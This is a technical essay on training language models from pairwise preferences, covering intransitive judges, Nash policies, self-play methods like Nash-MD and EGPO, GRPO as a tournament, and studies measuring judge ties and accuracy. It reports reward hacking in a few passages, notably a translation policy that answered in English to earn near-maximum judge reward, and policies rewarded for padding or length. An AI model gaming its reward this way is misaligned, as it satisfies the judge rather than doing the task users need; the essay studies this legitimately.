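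Using several baselines of different strengths keeps the reward sensitive to improvement over a wider range of policy strengths than a single baseline does. Suppose the policy beats a weak baseline 95 percent of the time, a medium one 50 percent and a strong one 5 percent, and its reward is the average of the three probabilities. The slope of the reward with respect to strength is then 0.115, less than half the maximum. After the policy has gained 2.9 in strength and matches the strong baseline, the slope is still 0.10, whereas the medium baseline alone would give 0.0475. Another gain of the same size reduces the slope to 0.017, so a set of baselines also stops being useful eventually, and it requires three judge calls per answer.

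With win-or-loss verdicts, a set of three baselines also makes complete ties rarer, because an answer can earn zero, one, two or three wins. To earn the full reward, the policy must beat all three baselines rather than just one. This makes no difference under Bradley–Terry, where any change that raises the win rate against one baseline raises it against all of them. But if the judge is intransitive, a policy trained against a single baseline can earn reward for beating it while losing to others.

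Renewing the baseline from the current policy keeps the win probability near one half and the slope near 0.25 throughout training. The average reward then stays around one half whether or not the policy is improving, so progress has to be measured some other way.

Even odds guarantee a steep curve but say nothing about how far apart the siblings stand on it. For a win-or-loss verdict, the variance splits into two parts:

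$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(P) + \mathbb{E}\big[P(1-P)\big]$$

The variance of the rewards within a group has two parts. The first comes from differences between the answers' chances of beating the baseline, and the policy can learn about those differences only from this part. The second comes from luck in individual verdicts. If all eight answers in a group are exactly as strong as the baseline, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. Fewer than one group in a hundred then ties, and the variance is at its maximum of 0.25, all of it due to luck. With a fixed baseline that every answer beats, the group would tie and produce no update. Tied groups are therefore a reliable sign that a reward no longer distinguishes between answers, but mixed verdicts can come from luck alone, so they don't reliably show that it still does.

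Strength in these formulas means strength as the judge scores it, which can be written as true quality plus a bonus for something irrelevant, such as length or a confident tone. The slope $P(1-P)$ multiplies both terms, so when a baseline saturates, the reward for better content and the reward for padding shrink by the same factor. At a 95 percent win rate, both are about a fifth of what they are at 50 percent. Renewing the baseline restores both in full. If the policy by then has little quality left to gain but can still add length, the renewed signal mostly rewards length.

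## What the mathematics says about training on comparisons alone

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a change that helps an answer against one opponent helps it against all of them. A pairwise judge need not behave that way. For example, it could prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.9.

| Chance of winning | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
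| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

No set of scores can reproduce this table, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Finding out how often real judges produce such cycles requires testing them, but the table alone is enough to work out how a cycle affects training.

If A is the fixed baseline, answer C earns 0.9, A itself 0.5 and B 0.1, so the policy settles on C. But C loses to B nine times in ten, and the training reward doesn't reflect this because B is never the opponent. The other baselines have the same problem. Against B the policy settles on A, which loses to C, and against C it settles on B, which loses to A.

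Updating the baseline doesn't help either. If the trainer replaces A with C once the policy has settled on C, the policy moves to B. After the next update it returns to A, where it started, even though each new policy beat the previous one 90 percent of the time.

Fitting a reward model to the judge's verdicts first does not always prevent cycling. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce a set of preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers supplied the training pairs. The fit matches each answer's average win rate over those pairs. If the pairs come from a policy that writes A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, C has an average win rate of 0.78 and gets the top score. If the policy mostly writes B, A gets the top score. Refitting the reward model to fresh answers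 after every round can therefore lead the policy through the same cycle.

### A policy that nothing beats

Game theory offers a target that still makes sense when preferences are cyclic. Let two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ each write an answer to the same prompt, and let the payoff of the first be its win rate:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

The second policy's payoff is one minus this number, so whatever one side gains the other loses. A Nash policy is one whose worst win rate, over all possible opponents, is as high as it can be:

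$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the A-B-C game, a policy that always writes the same answer has a worst win rate of 0.1. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time has a worst win rate of 0.5, because any single answer wins (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or exactly half, of its comparisons with this policy, and so does any mixture of answers. If the policy instead wrote A 40 percent of the time and B and C 30 percent each, C would win 54 percent of its comparisons with it.

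A Nash policy always exists when the number of possible answers is finite. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which shows that a player in this kind of game does equally well by committing to a mixture first or by responding to the opponent's mixture. Let $v$ be the best win rate a player can guarantee by committing first. The rules treat both players alike, so an opponent who commits first can also guarantee $v$, which leaves $1 - v$ for the player who responds. By the theorem, $v = 1 - v$, so $v$ is one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every other. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls such a policy a "von Neumann winner" and notes that voting theorists have studied the same idea as "maximal lotteries".

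Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two answers tie exactly, the Nash policy always gives the same answer when one answer beats all the others, and otherwise mixes several. If a policy that always gives the same answer is Nash, nothing beats that answer, so without ties it must beat everything else. Conversely, if one answer beats all the others, any policy that sometimes gives a different answer loses to it, so it cannot be Nash. A Nash mixture needs at least three answers, because with only two, always giving the stronger one would do better.

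A cycle therefore matters only if no answer beats every answer in it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the Nash policy always writes the fourth.

If the fourth answer is padded and the judge slightly overrates padding, the Nash policy still writes it every time. Munos and colleagues mention avoiding reward hacking as a potential advantage of optimizing preferences directly. This approach does remove the errors that come from reducing cyclic preferences to a single score, but it doesn't protect against the judge's own mistakes, because that judge decides which answer wins each comparison.

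Liu and colleagues also argue that an answer that beats all others is rare when there are many answers. They consider $m$ people who each rank $n$ answers at random, where some answers may be more appealing than others, but only by a bounded factor. As $n$ grows, the chance that some answer wins a majority against every other falls towards zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three people and almost as $1/n$ for a large odd number of them. This result depends heavily on the bound, which ensures that adding answers keeps adding serious contenders. That is a reasonable assumption for a contested question, but a poor one for a prompt with one clearly best answer.

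### A cycle among policies whose answers do not cycle

A judge can be perfectly consistent about single answers and still produce a cycle among policies. Munos and colleagues show this with a version of a classic puzzle about dice. The possible outcomes are the numbers 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. Three policies each pick one of three numbers at random:

| Policy | Outcomes | Win rate against the next policy |
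|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4, 9 | 5/9 against the second |
| Second | 1, 6, 8 | 5/9 against the third |
| Third | 3, 5, 7 | 5/9 against the first |

The first policy beats the second whenever it draws a 9, and also when it draws a 2 or a 4 and the second draws a 1. That makes five of the nine possible pairs, and the other two comparisons also give five of nine. All three policies average 5, so a pointwise judge that used these numbers as scores would rate them equal.

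This judge is transitive. Nine beats every other outcome, so a policy free to choose any outcome would learn to write only nines. The cycle arises because each of the three policies is a fixed mix of good and bad answers, like each checkpoint of a training run. A checkpoint can therefore beat the one before it, which beat the one before that, and still lose to the earliest of the three. Even with a transitive judge, a string of wins over recent checkpoints is weak evidence of progress.

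A judge's cycles may come from combining rankings that are each consistent, as the same nine numbers can illustrate. Suppose three people score three answers, giving A the scores 2, 4 and 9, B the scores 1, 6 and 8, and C the scores 3, 5 and 7, with the people in the same order each time. Each person ranks the answers consistently, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A single judge that follows the majority of its criteria will also cycle if three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and completeness, rank the answers as these people do.

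### Self-play goes in circles while its average settles

Finding the Nash policy is harder than defining it. The natural method is self-play, in which the policy competes against itself. Self-play preference optimization, which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this in two steps, set out by Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*. The reward of an answer is its win rate against the current policy, and the update multiplies the answer's probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

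$$r_t(y) = \mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, r_t(y)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the policy in the A-B-C game starts by writing A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each, C has the highest reward, 0.66, because it beats A, the most common answer. As C becomes common, B starts to win, and then A does. With a large step size of 5, the policy writes C 85 percent of the time after three updates, B 83 percent of the time after five, and A 80 percent of the time after nine.

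Smaller steps slow the circling but do not bring the policy closer to the even mixture. The even mixture wins exactly half the time against every policy, so the rewards never favor it. A short calculation shows that, in this game, every update slightly increases the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the policy and the even mixture, unless the policy starts exactly there.

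The average of all the policies from the run behaves much better, provided the steps are small enough. Each policy wins half the time against itself, so the average reward over the run is one half. These updates have "no regret", meaning that over a long run, no fixed answer would have averaged a noticeably higher reward than the policies did. A fixed answer's average reward is its win rate against the average policy, so no answer beats the average policy by more than a small margin, and the average policy is therefore nearly a Nash policy.

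This guarantee is awkward for language models because using the mixture means storing every past version of the model and picking one at random for each prompt. The margin also shrinks slowly. According to the comparison of methods in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), the number of updates self-play preference optimization needs grows roughly as one over the square of the margin, so halving the margin takes about four times as many updates.

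Direct Nash Optimization, by Rosset and colleagues, keeps the same idealized update but replaces reinforcement learning with a simpler regression. In the practical version, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge ranks them by their win rates. Training then uses only pairs of answers far apart in the ranking and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Again, only the average is guaranteed to reach a Nash policy.

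Rosset and colleagues add a second guarantee, that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

Their term for this, "monotonic improvement", overstates the result. Every update in the circling run above satisfies the inequality, since it is the same update. Beating the previous policy may well mean progress if the judge is transitive and the policy is already close to its best answers. With the A-B-C judge, the policy beats its predecessor at every update and still keeps circling.

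The experiment used GPT-4 both to judge answers and to supply additional ones for the ranking. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7 to 33 percent. This is a large gain, but the benchmark compares the model with only one fixed opponent, so the result shows little about whether the final policy is hard to beat in general.

### How a penalty makes the last policy settle

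Munos and colleagues change the game so that each player pays for leaving the starting policy $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu)$$

The penalty adds curvature to a payoff that was linear in each player's mixture. This curvature gives the game exactly one Nash policy and creates a pull toward it that plain self-play lacks.

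Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. The blend multiplies the two probabilities of each answer together, after raising them to powers $1 - \eta\tau$ and $\eta\tau$. The update then starts from this blend and uses it as the opponent as well. With step sizes that shrink at the right rate, the last policy approaches the penalized Nash policy $\pi^*_\tau$, and after $T$ updates

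$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

No one has to store past policies. The trainer needs only the current model and the starting one.

The penalty also changes the policy that training aims for. Suppose the starting policy writes A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each. With $\tau = 0.4$, the penalized Nash policy for the A-B-C judge writes A 73 percent, B 6 percent and C 21 percent of the time, and always writing C would beat it 77 percent of the time. With $\tau = 0.04$, the shares are 35, 26 and 39 percent, and always writing C would win only 53 percent of the time. The weaker penalty gives a policy much closer to the true Nash policy, but the bound above then requires a hundred times as many updates for the same accuracy.

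Extragradient methods, which EGPO adapts for language models, deal with circling by first taking a trial step, in which the policy is updated against itself. The policy then returns to where it was and takes the real step against the trial policy. In the A-B-C game, a policy that mostly writes A takes a trial step towards C. The real step is then computed against a policy that writes more C, so it favours B more than the trial step did, because B beats C. Zhou and colleagues proved that, with the penalty, the remaining distance to the penalized Nash policy shrinks by a constant factor per update. If the penalty is made small in proportion to the accuracy wanted, the last policy also comes close to a Nash policy of the original game. If the comparisons are noisy, the distance shrinks at the same rate but stops at a floor set by the amount of noise.

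| Method | Opponent in each update | What provably converges |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play preference optimization | current policy | average of all past policies |
| Direct Nash Optimization | current policy | average of all past policies |
| Nash-MD | blend of current and starting policy | last policy, to the penalized Nash policy |
| EGPO | trial policy one step ahead | last policy, to the penalized Nash policy and, with a small enough penalty, close to the original one |

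These proofs treat the policy as a table with a separate number for every possible answer, which is far from how a language model works. EGPO's proof requires a step size of at most $1/(\tau + 2N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. With $\tau = 0.04$, halving the distance takes about 120 updates for three answers and about 35 million for a million answers, and a language model can write vastly more answers than that. Real runs use much larger steps, which may still work, but the theorem does not cover them.

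The reported training runs provide some evidence for these methods but very little for cycles. Munos and colleagues trained summarization policies against different opponents and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare their summaries. A policy trained only against the starting policy beat it 94 percent of the time but lost 79 percent of its comparisons with a policy trained by self-play. The self-play policy also beat the starting policy more often, 98 percent of the time, so this was not an example of the fixed-baseline trap. The policy trained against the starting policy had learned less, as one would expect once it usually won and its reward had flattened.

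The strongest of these policies was trained against a Nash-MD opponent close to the current policy, with a weight of only one eighth on the starting policy. It beat the self-play policy 59 percent of the time and a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 60 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues say they meant the experiment to illustrate the approach, not to rank the methods. Three of the policies in their comparison form a cycle, but each beats the next only about 51 percent of the time, a margin that sampling noise could easily produce.

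Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2-2b, with another copy as the judge. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the starting policy 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for Nash-MD, and won 53 to 54 percent of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. They also report that the judge behaved intransitively. A policy trained with a rival method, magnetic preference optimization, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting policy, yet beat Nash-MD head to head. A single strength per policy therefore can't fit the win rates exactly, although the results don't form a cycle, since both policies beat the starting policy. As the dice example shows, this can happen even when the judge ranks single answers perfectly.

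### GRPO as a tournament

GRPO is not designed to find a Nash policy, but with sibling comparisons it turns into a form of self-play. The analysis in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* covers any reward that depends on an answer's siblings. It considers GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and shows that the expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y))\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1}$$

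where $\mathrm{own}(y)$ is the reward an answer can expect for itself, $\mathrm{ext}(y)$ is the total reward its siblings can expect when it is in the group, and $G$ is the size of the group. To raise the group's average reward, the update would need $\alpha = +1$. GRPO's negative value means that training discourages an answer for helping its siblings and reinforces it for hurting them. Each answer in effect competes for its margin over the others, and these margins sum to zero.

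A designer may add a bonus for answers that differ from others to the same prompt, to encourage variety, but GRPO with two answers per prompt cancels this bonus completely. In one experiment, the reward was meant to make a model's answers to survey questions match the spread of human answers. Training with groups of two raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model collapsed onto the most common answer.

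When a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, the answers share one point, so win rates within a group always average one half, whatever the policy writes. The average reward is therefore constant, and an algorithm that followed its true gradient would never change the policy. GRPO does change it, because it reinforces each answer by the amount its win rate exceeds one half. On average, this amount is the answer's win rate against the current policy minus one half, which is the signal that self-play uses.

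With the A-B-C judge, the expected update is zero only at the even mixture or when the policy writes a single answer. Near the even mixture, the update moves the policy around that point rather than towards it. A real run may also get stuck when one answer dominates. If the policy writes C 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent, only 8 percent of groups of eight contain B. The other groups contain only C and produce no update.

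The paper also shows that, in general, such an update is not the gradient of any function of the policy. The test is to go around a loop of comparisons and add up how far each win probability exceeds one half. If the update were a gradient, the sum would be zero, because a function has no net change along a path that returns to its starting point. In the A-B-C cycle, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2.

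Transitive judges usually fail this test as well. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.9. The margins around the loop, measured as win probability minus 0.5, are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.4, which add up to 0.4. A judge passes only if its margins are differences between fixed scores, as when it prefers A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with 0.7 and A to C with 0.8. Bradley–Terry probabilities do not have this form, because they level off as the gap between two answers' scores grows.

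Yet training with a transitive judge need not cycle. If one answer beats all the others, its expected reward is above one half against any mixture that contains other answers, while the average reward stays at one half, so the expected update always reinforces it. The absence of an objective therefore means only that no single number measures progress. Training still moves toward the winning answer, which is the longest one the policy can write if the judge consistently prefers longer answers.

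The tournament result also matters when a trainer adds a pointwise score to the sibling win rate. An answer's own score slightly raises the group's average score, so subtracting the average cancels part of it, whereas the average win rate is fixed, so none of the answer's win rate cancels. GRPO therefore amplifies the win rate relative to the score by $G/(G-1)$, which is 2 in groups of two and 1.14 in groups of eight, so a balance tuned at one group size will be off at another.

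### Is the Nash policy the right target?

The Nash policy depends little on how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another. If one answer beats every other 51 percent of the time, the policy always writes it, just as it would if the answer won 99 percent of the time. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that this still holds under a wide range of changes to the payoff, as long as the payoff for winning at least half the time is no lower than the payoff for a tie, and the payoff for winning less than half the time is lower.

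Win rates may not reflect how much better one answer is than another, as an example from Munos and colleagues shows. Three answers have Bradley–Terry strengths of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy writes the weakest answer two thirds of the time and the strongest one third of the time, for an average strength of 0.73. Another always writes the middle answer. The second policy has a lower average strength but wins 50.5 percent of their comparisons, because a win counts the same however large the difference in strength. If the choice of policy were unrestricted, always writing the strongest answer would be best by both measures, but a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can limit a model to mixtures like the first.

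Shi and colleagues regard the insensitivity as a strength, and they have a point when the rewards come from a judge. If a judge reports a probability of 0.7 when 0.9 would be right, the winner stays the same as long as every preference is on the correct side of 0.5. A trainer who trusts the probabilities can instead use their log-odds as the payoff, which gives decisive wins more weight and still selects an answer that beats all others, if one exists. If the preference for C over A in the cycle drops to 0.6, the ordinary Nash policy writes A, B and C 44, 11 and 44 percent of the time. The log-odds version writes them 46, 8 and 46 percent of the time, so changing the payoff makes little difference here.

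However, it can be very hard to tell which side of one half a preference falls on, and near one half a tiny change in the preference can greatly change the Nash policy. If the preference for C over A falls further, to 0.501, the Nash policy writes A and C about half the time each and hardly ever writes B. At 0.499, A beats both rivals and the Nash policy writes only A. A change far smaller than any judge's error has replaced half of the policy's output. Munos and colleagues give smoothness as an advantage of the Nash policy, and in their example of a population with three evenly matched tastes, it does change smoothly while the reward-maximizing answer flips. The policy changes smoothly while the preferences form a cycle, but it jumps when the cycle breaks, as it does here between 0.501 and 0.499.

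Another complaint is that the Nash policy can ignore minority preferences. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40 percent prefer B, the Nash policy always writes A. One might instead want a policy that writes the two answers in those proportions, a goal called preference matching. Shi and colleagues proved that no payoff computed from the pairwise preferences by a smooth, learnable formula can guarantee a unique Nash policy that matches such a target, even if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When no answer beats all the others, the Nash policy does mix answers, and Liu and colleagues value it for preserving minority views in that case. But this mixing results from a cycle in the preferences and does not measure how many people hold each view.

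How much this matters depends on what the 60 percent measures. If it is the share of people who prefer A, always writing A ignores a large minority. With most judge rewards, though, it is closer to one judge's uncertainty about which answer is correct. It would be strange to respond to that uncertainty by writing B 40 percent of the time.

The best argument for the Nash policy may come from voting theory. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result that this policy is the only solution with two kinds of consistency. First, if two groups of voters would each choose the same mixture, the combined group would choose it too. Second, adding a near-copy of one answer doesn't change the other answers' shares. If the policy learns a second wording of A and the judge treats both wordings alike, the two together still get a third of the probability, and B and C keep their shares. An average win rate lacks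 this property, because each extra copy of A in the pool is another answer that C beats, which raises C's average. This is an important advantage of the Nash policy for language models, which can write the same answer in countless ways.

### Judging on several criteria

If cycles come from adding several criteria together, one remedy is to judge each criterion separately. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the judge compare two answers on each item of a checklist written for the prompt. They found that this reduces intransitivity but does not eliminate it, since a judge's preferences can form a cycle even on a single item.

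The argument that guaranteed a win rate of one half fails when each criterion is scored separately. Suppose response A always beats response B on accuracy but always loses to it on style, and a policy is scored by its win rate on its worse criterion. A policy that commits first can do no better than write each response half the time. If the opponent then always writes A, the policy's win rate on accuracy is 25 percent. If the opponent commits first, the policy can copy it and get 50 percent on both criteria. Because the order of play now matters, neither the minimax theorem nor the standard proof for self-play applies.

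Zhang and colleagues choose the cautious order, in which the policy commits first and then faces the worst criterion and the worst opponent. To keep the opponent from being impossibly strong, they penalize it for leaving the starting policy $\mu$. For a single prompt, the value of a policy is

$$V(\pi) = \min_k \min_{\pi'} \big[\mathcal{P}^k(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu)\big]$$

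where $k$ runs over the criteria and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They call the policy with the highest value the maximum entropy Blackwell winner, after the statistician David Blackwell. A best policy by this measure exists even when every criterion is cyclic.

The penalty also removes the need to train an opponent, because the worst opponent is the starting policy with its probabilities shifted towards the answers that do best against $\pi$, and a formula gives the size of the shift. The training algorithm, PROSPER, samples answers from the current and the starting policy, finds the criterion on which the current policy is weakest for that prompt, and gives more weight to the starting policy's most successful answers. An answer's reward is its win rate against this weighted set. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and report that PROSPER outperformed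 every method they compared it with on instruction following and general chat.

Emphasizing the weakest criterion makes it harder for a policy to earn reward by increasing one quality, such as length, at the expense of the others. It also gives a badly worded checklist item a lot of influence, because the policy may look weakest on an item that the judge misreads. The opponents all come from the starting policy. A smaller $\beta$ selects that policy's best answers but cannot produce better ones, so once the policy being trained beats those answers on every criterion, the reward flattens, as it does with any beaten baseline.

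## Tests of judges on fixed answers

Researchers can work out mathematically what ties and cycles do to training, but they have to measure how often real judges produce them. The method that needs the fewest resources does not involve a policy. Researchers collect a set of answers, have a judge rate them in several formats, and compare the verdicts with human ratings or another known order. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for machine translation. They then trained a translation model on the verdicts of similar judges, so their study also gives some idea of how well tests on fixed answers predict training results.

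### Translations judged alone and side by side

Yang and colleagues had two strong models judge the same translations under two prompts. The pointwise prompt contained a source sentence and one translation. The group prompt contained two to four translations and asked for a written comparison, a ranking and a score for each translation.

| Judge | Top scores, judged alone | Top scores, judged together | Ranking accuracy, alone | Ranking accuracy, together |
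|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% | 52% | 68% |

The ranges cover seven datasets, and the accuracies are averages over six of them, excluding the one labeled for the study. Random scoring is 40 percent accurate.

One of the paper's examples shows how comparison can help. A Chinese restaurant notice offers a discount on all meals, written literally as "seven-five", which means customers pay 75 percent of the price. One translation read "75% off" and the other "25% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave each a 10 when it judged them separately, because both are fluent and plausible. When it judged them together, it gave the wrong one a 1 and the right one a 10. The two discounts can't both be correct, so seeing them side by side gives the judge a reason to check.

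The largest gains came on difficult passages full of idioms, slang and technical terms. Each pair contained an expert's translation, which counted as the right answer, and the best of four attempts by a weaker system. Gemini's accuracy rose from 51 to 89 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 47 to 82 percent.

Yang and colleagues describe pointwise accuracy at this level as close to random, which may be too harsh because their measure counts a tie as an error whenever the correct answer is not a tie. A judge that gives 10 to both translations in half the pairs and orders the other half correctly would get 50 percent, the same as a judge that orders every pair at random. In training, the first judge would give a correct update or none, while the second would update the policy in the wrong direction half the time.

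Comparing the three trained judges helps to separate these possibilities. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. GRRM, which judges whole groups, averaged 64 percent, and a pointwise judge that reasons before printing a score averaged 49 percent. The third was a classic reward model, which rates one translation at a time but gives decimal scores that seldom tie. It matched GRRM on the five ordinary test sets, averaging 62.8 percent to GRRM's 62.5. GRRM led only on the difficult passages, by 74 to 59 percent.

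On ordinary translations, a judge can apparently get most of the benefit of comparison just by avoiding ties. The difficult passages seem to require more, but GRRM's lead there may come as much from its written reasoning as from the group format, because the classic reward model does no reasoning. MT-Ranker, an existing pairwise judge without written reasoning, also beat the classic model on those passages, scoring 66 percent, but did worse than it on every ordinary set.

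All these figures probably overstate how well the judges would do during reinforcement learning. When the researchers picked human-rated translations at random, many groups clustered near the top of the scale, so they required each group to include the best- and worst-rated translations available. A policy's own samples may not vary as widely in quality.

### A reward that reaches its ceiling early

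Yang and colleagues next trained a translator on groups of four sampled translations. With the pointwise judge, the average reward climbed close to its maximum early in the run. With GRRM, it rose more slowly and kept fluctuating below the maximum.

The slower curve alone is weak evidence of better training, because GRRM's scores are relative to the group. What settles the matter is the grade that a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the finished translators on a 100-point scale:

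| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Pointwise judge with reasoning | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Classic reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The policy trained on the pointwise judge learned to answer in English when the task called for another language, while still earning close to the maximum reward. The early plateau therefore reflected reward hacking as well as saturation. A fixed test of Chinese and English translations did little to reveal this, because the policy improved at translating into English.

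The pointwise format cannot be the only cause. CometKiwi, an established quality estimator that also scores translations one at a time, raised the grade for the seven European languages to 75.4. The reasoning judge was trained only on Chinese and English examples and performed poorly on other languages, although GRRM performed well on them with the same limited training.

Judging answers together may help here, because an English answer stands out beside a German one. It would no longer help once every answer in the group was in English. The paper acknowledges the more general weakness that a relative judge can give a high score to the best of several bad translations.

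### Does low variance really erase the signal?

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of signal to frequent top scores, which they say reduce the variance within a group and so shrink the standardized advantages. But the GRPO formula in their paper divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the gaps between scores, so the advantages vanish only if all four scores are equal.

The top-score rates give an estimate of how common that is. If each translation independently had a 64 percent chance of the top score, which was Gemini's worst pointwise rate, all four translations would get the top score in 17 percent of groups of four. At 40 percent, its worst rate for group judging, this would happen in under 3 percent of groups. Translations of an easy sentence tend to score well together, so the real shares are probably higher, but most groups would still produce a full-sized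 update.

The explanation does hold if the training run left out the division by the standard deviation, and it probably did. The researchers state in an appendix that they dropped this step when training the judge and that the translator's settings were largely the same. They also report shrinking the translator's rewards to between 0 and 0.1 to make the gradients smaller, a change that the division would have canceled.

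Without the division, a group scored 10, 10, 10 and 9 gets advantages about an eighth as large as one scored 10, 7, 4 and 1. In that case, saturation weakens the update from nearly every group long before all the scores within a group begin to tie.

### Scores that bunch at 0 and 9

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compared the formats on simulated moon landings, using the simulator's calculation of how well each flight went as the answer key. Yu wrote 2,046 short descriptions, each covering a flight from some moment to its end, with positions, speeds and engine use but no rewards. Two Gemini models then scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions for the same moment, or compared two at a time.

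| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of separate scores | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy of rankings | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of direct comparisons | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Pairs tied by separate scores | 47% | 50% |

A tie earns half credit here, so the tie rule doesn't create the gap, though it might in the translation study. The stronger model was better than the weaker one at ranking but worse at scoring, because its scores bunched at two values. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, together nearly half the set. Its rankings tied only 2.7 percent of pairs.

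Ties explain only part of the difference in accuracy between Flash's scores and its rankings. The scores were 55.3 percent accurate overall, with ties counted as half correct, which means they ordered about 61 percent of the untied pairs correctly. The rankings were 66 percent accurate on almost all the pairs, including close ones that the scores left tied.

Flaws in the answer key partly explain the low accuracy in every format. Both models agreed with the simulator only 62 to 66 percent of the time when one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In three quarters of the timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator withheld its landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't mention that condition. When one craft had crashed and the other hadn't, the rankings were essentially perfect.

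When two flights were almost equally good, all the formats did little better than chance. Rankings put such flights in order anyway, so they replace many harmless ties with guesses. To measure the harm, Yu trained a lander on artificially corrupted comparisons. When about a quarter of the verdicts were reversed, mostly among close pairs, the final return was 258, compared with 262 with clean verdicts. It fell to 70 when the same share of reversals was spread evenly over all pairs.

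Yu's result gives no reassurance about a judge that settles close cases by a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

### How much expected scores help

If ties are a large part of the problem, expected scores should help with little extra computation. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested them in *ActiveUltraFeedback* on 60,829 pairs of answers with a known preference. Their judge, the open model Qwen3-235B, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer's score was the average of the four grades. Averaging alone prevents many ties, because four whole-number grades can produce 17 different averages.

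| Scoring method | Preferred answer ahead | Tied | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | 76.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Printed integers | 75.4% | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| Expected scores after written reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| Printed integers after written reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 14.5% |

Melikidze and colleagues chose expected scores without reasoning, which put the preferred answer ahead most often. The choice looks less obvious after subtracting the correctly ordered and tied pairs, which leaves pairs in the wrong order and, especially in the last row, some unreadable verdicts. Replacing printed integers with expected scores put the preferred answer ahead in 1.3 percentage points more of the pairs, but behind in about 13 points more. Random guessing would split the former ties about evenly, so either the two methods also disagree on many pairs that were not tied, or the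 published percentages do not count ties in the way the paper describes.

Two other tests in the paper are easier to interpret. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the same judge got 74.4 percent with expected scores and 69.8 percent with its most probable integer. On AlpacaEval, using expected scores raised agreement with human preferences from 60.4 to 62.7 percent, but lowered the rank correlation with human annotations from 0.70 to 0.67.

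The expected score lost most of its benefit when the judge wrote out its reasoning before grading. For 88 percent of the prompts, the judge then put nearly all its probability on a single grade for each quality of both answers, so the expected score was almost the same as that grade. Reasoning also made judging about fifteen times slower.

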